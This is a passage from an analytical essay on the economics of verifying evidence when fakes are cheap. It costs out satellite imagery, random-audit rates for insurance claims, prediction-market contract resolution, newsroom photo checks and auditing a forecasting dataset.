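Bellingcat's *SkyFi*, an investigators' guide to an online marketplace for satellite images, lists prices from $3.75 per square kilometre, with a minimum order of 5 to 25 square kilometres. Ordering a new image costs $200 to $750, and delivery takes about 24 hours. SkyFi itself advertises existing high-resolution images from $15. Radar images, which can show the ground at night and through cloud, cost more. In its August price list, SkyFi (2025) charged $450 for an existing radar image from one supplier and $1,050 to $3,750 for a new one.

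Images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites are free. They are too coarse to show a dented car, but they can show whether a large building is still standing. In May 2026 *The Washington Post* used them to check satellite images published by Iranian state-affiliated media, which had an obvious interest in the result. The Iranian images were more detailed, and the comparison made that detail harder to fabricate. Kelevitch (2026) explains in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* that the newspaper worked out the locations shown in 128 Iranian images and compared 109 of them with Sentinel-2 images. It documented damage to at least 228 structures and pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites.

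The *Post* needed the free images because American companies had withheld theirs since April at their government's request. In late November, Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) attributed the request to fears that Iran could use the images to target US troops. Governments tend to restrict images of the places where independent evidence is most valuable. Free images can also arrive late. Williams (2026), in *EU Satellite Imagery Delayed Over Gaza and Parts of West Bank*, found that the European Union had been delaying images of Gaza and parts of the West Bank by 24 hours since March 28, which can be too long for an editor, though it hardly matters for a dataset.

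### How many claims must an insurer audit?

An insurer can pay most small claims on the photographs alone and choose some at random for a thorough audit. Let a be the share it audits, and suppose that an audit always exposes a fake. With G, F and P standing for the payout, the cost of the fake and the penalty, as before, faking doesn't pay if

(1 − a)G − aP − F ≤ 0

Rearranging gives G − F ≤ a(G + P), so the insurer must audit at least

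a ≥ (G − F) / (G + P)

For an $800 claim with a $4,000 penalty and a free fake, the required audit rate is 800/4,800, or 16.7%. If each audit costs $50, the average cost is $8.33 per claim. If a fake costs $300, the insurer has to audit only 10.4% of claims. The table gives the required audit rate and the average cost per claim for different penalties.

| Penalty | Fake costs $300 | Fake is free |
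|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | 10.4% ($5.21) | 16.7% ($8.33) |
| $1,000 | 27.8% ($13.89) | 44.4% ($22.22) |
| None | 62.5% ($31.25) | 100% ($50.00) |

With a $4,000 penalty, fakes that cost nothing to make add about $3 to the cost of checking each claim. Without a penalty, the insurer has to audit everything, because a faker who loses nothing when caught can try again. Cheap fakes therefore make low-cost checking unworkable mainly where the institution doesn't know who submitted the evidence or can't punish a lie. A driver insured under a legal name has something to lose, but a shopper who can open a new account after each rejected refund may not. Auditing every claim for a broken $15 mug, at $50 per audit, would cost the retailer more than refunding them all.

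If random audits deter every faker, they are worth their cost of $8.33 per claim when more than about 1% of claims would be fake without them. The audits would then find almost no fakes, which might tempt a manager to cancel them.

The calculation assumes that an audit catches every fake. If it catches only six in ten, the required audit rate rises from 16.7% to 27.8% when a fake is free to make and the penalty is $4,000. With no penalty, even auditing every claim wouldn't be enough. If audits catch every fake but the insurer can prove intent only half the time, the average penalty falls to $2,000 and the insurer has to audit 28.6% of claims.

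The formula also assumes that claimants know the odds and care only about their average gain. Most people are probably more honest than that, so a lower rate may be enough for them. Others are desperate or wrongly believe they will never be caught, and the calculated rate won't stop them. An insurer could learn more than the formula provides by varying the rate between regions and comparing the results.

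An insurer can spend less on audits by using a detector to choose which claims to examine. Suppose the detector flags one fake in five and 5% of genuine photographs, and 1% of photographs are fake. If the insurer audits every flagged claim, it spends about $2.58 per claim and still examines more than the required one fake in six. But this works only until fraudsters learn which pictures pass. That knowledge doesn't help them avoid random audits, so the insurer should keep some even if the detector seems to work well.

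### An $800 insurance claim

The insurer of the driver with the dented door could require photographs through its own app and audit one claim in six. At $40 an hour, a $50 audit pays for 75 minutes of staff time, enough for a live video inspection, a call to the repair shop and a search for earlier claims. Averaged over all claims, the audits and the $1 app check would cost about $9.33 per claim, or 1.2% of the payout. The audits would also help the insurer decide how much to set aside for future claims, a task Debevoise warns could become harder as fakes increase.

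The same audit rate would be too low for large claims. If the penalty is $4,000 and a fake costs nothing to make, the insurer would have to audit 67% of $8,000 claims and 95% of $80,000 claims, so it might as well inspect all the $80,000 claims.

These checks would still miss some old dents presented as new and repair shops that inflate their estimates. The insurer could reduce the first problem by asking for photographs of the whole car when the policy begins. It would struggle to deter drivers who exaggerate a real dent, since they often face no penalty.

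### A $10 million event contract

Suppose people have bet $10 million on whether a span of the Kerch Strait Bridge will collapse before the end of the month. If someone could win the whole sum with a fake and the penalty were $4,000, the formula would give an audit rate of 99.96%. The exchange should investigate every contract of this size before paying.

It could order a new optical image for $750 and a radar image for $3,750 in case clouds block the optical one. Two analysts could each spend ten hours examining the images and contacting sources on both sides, which would add $2,000 at $100 an hour. Waiting a week for corrections would cost the bettors about $9,600 in lost interest at 5% a year. The total is about $16,100, or 0.16% of the money at stake, most of it lost interest. The image prices are real, but the analysts' pay and the interest rate are assumptions.

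Checking satellite images would probably expose a generated video of a broken bridge. It wouldn't stop someone with advance knowledge of an attack from betting on it, or prevent a corrupt analyst from misreporting the images. Satellite companies might also refuse to supply pictures of the area.

Identifying bettors would make punishment for falsifying a result more likely. *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that American exchanges will have to collect data on traders' identities from January 29, 2027. That may deter people from betting under their own names on a result they plan to falsify, but they could still ask a friend to place the bet or use an anonymous account on an overseas exchange.

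### A breaking news image

A news editor needs to check every picture the newsroom wants to publish. Checking only one in six wouldn't deter anonymous strangers from posting fakes, because they have almost nothing to lose.

The hour of checks described earlier costs about $40. A 20-minute live video call with the photographer would bring the total to about $53. If the photographer is still at the scene, the editor can ask them to point the camera at a particular street sign or shopfront. Someone who generated the picture at home would have trouble doing this. A photographer who had to flee the fire would too, so a failed call shouldn't count as proof of fraud.

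Phoning the fire department first makes sense because it takes about ten minutes and lets the newsroom publish the confirmed facts without the picture. The newsroom can then use the remaining checks to decide whether to add the picture. If ten newsrooms shared the work, each would pay about $5, but a mistake would appear in all ten. They should therefore name whoever did the checking and not treat ten identical conclusions as independent confirmation.

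A trader who acts within four minutes of seeing the picture can still be fooled by a fake. So can an editor in a place where officials lie and witnesses can't speak safely. In such cases, satellite images may help with a later story, but not with the first one.

### A dataset of 1,000 questions

A dataset needs audits to measure its errors and find some of them. Auditing a sample won't deter fraud, because nobody submits a claim that the researchers could penalise.

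Three AI resolvers could answer all 1,000 questions for about $600 if each search task costs $0.20, as Liu and colleagues assumed for an AI check. In the dataset by Bosse and colleagues, the resolvers disagreed on about 9% of questions, which would be 87 of the questions here. A person could settle those, check another 100 at random, and examine 100 that depend on a single source. At 13 minutes each, these 287 checks would take about 62 hours and cost $2,490. Repeating the AI searches after six months to find retractions would bring the total to about $3,700, or $3.70 per question.

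Checking all 1,000 by hand would cost about $8,700. The cheaper plan might miss a planted report that several outlets had copied, especially if all three resolvers accepted it. Expert forecasters may charge more than $40 an hour, which would raise the cost of both plans.

### Writing rules before the event

Many disputes take less work to prevent than to investigate. Liu and colleagues recommend clear wording, explicit data sources, cutoff times, rules for edge cases and prompt clarifications. They mention a dispute over whether the company Strategy had sold Bitcoin in time. The company sold before the market's deadline but disclosed the sale afterwards. Rules that specified whether the sale date or the disclosure date counted could have prevented the dispute.

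Premature proposals caused more than half the challenges that Liu and colleagues studied, and software could reject them. Some contracts can pay "yes" as soon as an event happens but must wait until the deadline to pay "no", so the software would need a separate earliest date for each answer.

For the Kerch Strait Bridge contract, the rules could define a collapse as a gap in the roadway at least ten metres long. They could require images from two named satellite companies, taken before and after the deadline, because an image from January 3 can show that the bridge is broken but not that it broke by December 31. The rules could also name a third source to use if the two companies' images conflict or neither company can supply one, and require stakes to be returned if that source fails too.

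A fallback source should apply when the main source looks wrong, as well as when it is offline. The rules for the Myrnohrad market could have required the resolver to consult another map whenever the front line moved just before the deadline. They could also have had the resolver use the map as it stood three days later to decide where the front line had been on November 15. The resolver might still have needed judgement to compare the maps, but the false advance would have disappeared from the map before anyone was paid. Traders who needed their money sooner could have sold their contracts.

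Exchanges can also limit the gain from a false result. Rearranging the audit inequality gives the largest prize that a given chance of detection can protect:

G ≤ (F + aP) / (1 − a)

Suppose tampering with a thermometer costs nothing, investigators identify half the culprits in time to stop the payment, and those culprits lose $20,000 each. Tampering doesn't pay on average if each person can win no more than $20,000. The limit has to apply to each person, because a cheat could otherwise open ten accounts and win $200,000, though a group of friends could still get around it.

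Sometimes it is best not to ask the question. The CFTC's June proposal on public-interest reviews listed manipulation risk and "integrity deficits" in settlement among the factors to consider, according to Proskauer's *CFTC Proposes New Framework for Event Contracts*. Exchanges could also check whether fees would cover the cost of verification. The images and analysts for the bridge contract cost $6,500, so an exchange charging a 1% fee would need at least $650,000 in bets to cover them. For a smaller contract, the exchange should use cheaper evidence that is still good enough, or not list the contract. Researchers can likewise drop questions they can't verify, and editors can leave out pictures.

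### People who can't produce the evidence

Insurers can't solve the problem by refusing every claim that is hard to check. Someone who bought a sofa from a neighbour for cash has no shop to confirm the sale. A customer with an old phone may be unable to use the app, and one with a poor connection may fail a video inspection. Debevoise also suggests asking for original documents by post, but a customer who sends the only copy could lose it.

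If 5% of 100,000 claimants couldn't use the app, sending an adjuster to each at the $680 flood rate would cost the insurer $3.4 million, about four times the cost of auditing one claim in six. Paying each of these 5,000 claimants $50 to have a local repair shop take the photographs would cost $250,000. Some shops might help customers cheat, but random audits could cover these claims too.

False accusations can cost more than the audits. Suppose all 100,000 claimants are honest, and the insurer audits one in six and wrongly judges 2% of the audited claims to be fake. About 333 people then each lose their $800 payment and pay a $4,000 penalty, for a total of about $1.6 million. The audits cost about $833,000. People with few records would probably be overrepresented among the 333, because they have less evidence to correct a mistake.

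An insurer should therefore require stronger proof for a penalty than for a delay or a further question. Some fraudsters would then escape punishment, so the insurer would have to audit more claims to deter the rest. If stronger proof cut the average penalty from $4,000 to $2,000, the extra audits would cost about $6 per claim. That seems a reasonable price for sparing most of the people who would otherwise be wrongly punished.

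In journalism, official confirmation can be a poor test when the officials are involved in the events being reported. Williams gives the example of the Israeli army demolishing homes in Hebron, in the West Bank. A satellite photographed the city on October 26, but images of its western half became available only the next day. If an editor had insisted on confirmation from the army, the army could have decided which of the residents' pictures reached the public. Two residents who filmed from different windows and didn't know each other might provide better evidence.

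Datasets that rely only on official figures have a similar bias. They include fewer questions about places with weak statistical agencies or little press coverage, so a high score may be weak evidence of how well a model forecasts events there. Researchers could pay local reporters to verify some of those outcomes. At $40 an hour, two hours on each of 50 questions would cost $4,000, slightly more than all the other checks on the 1,000-question dataset combined.
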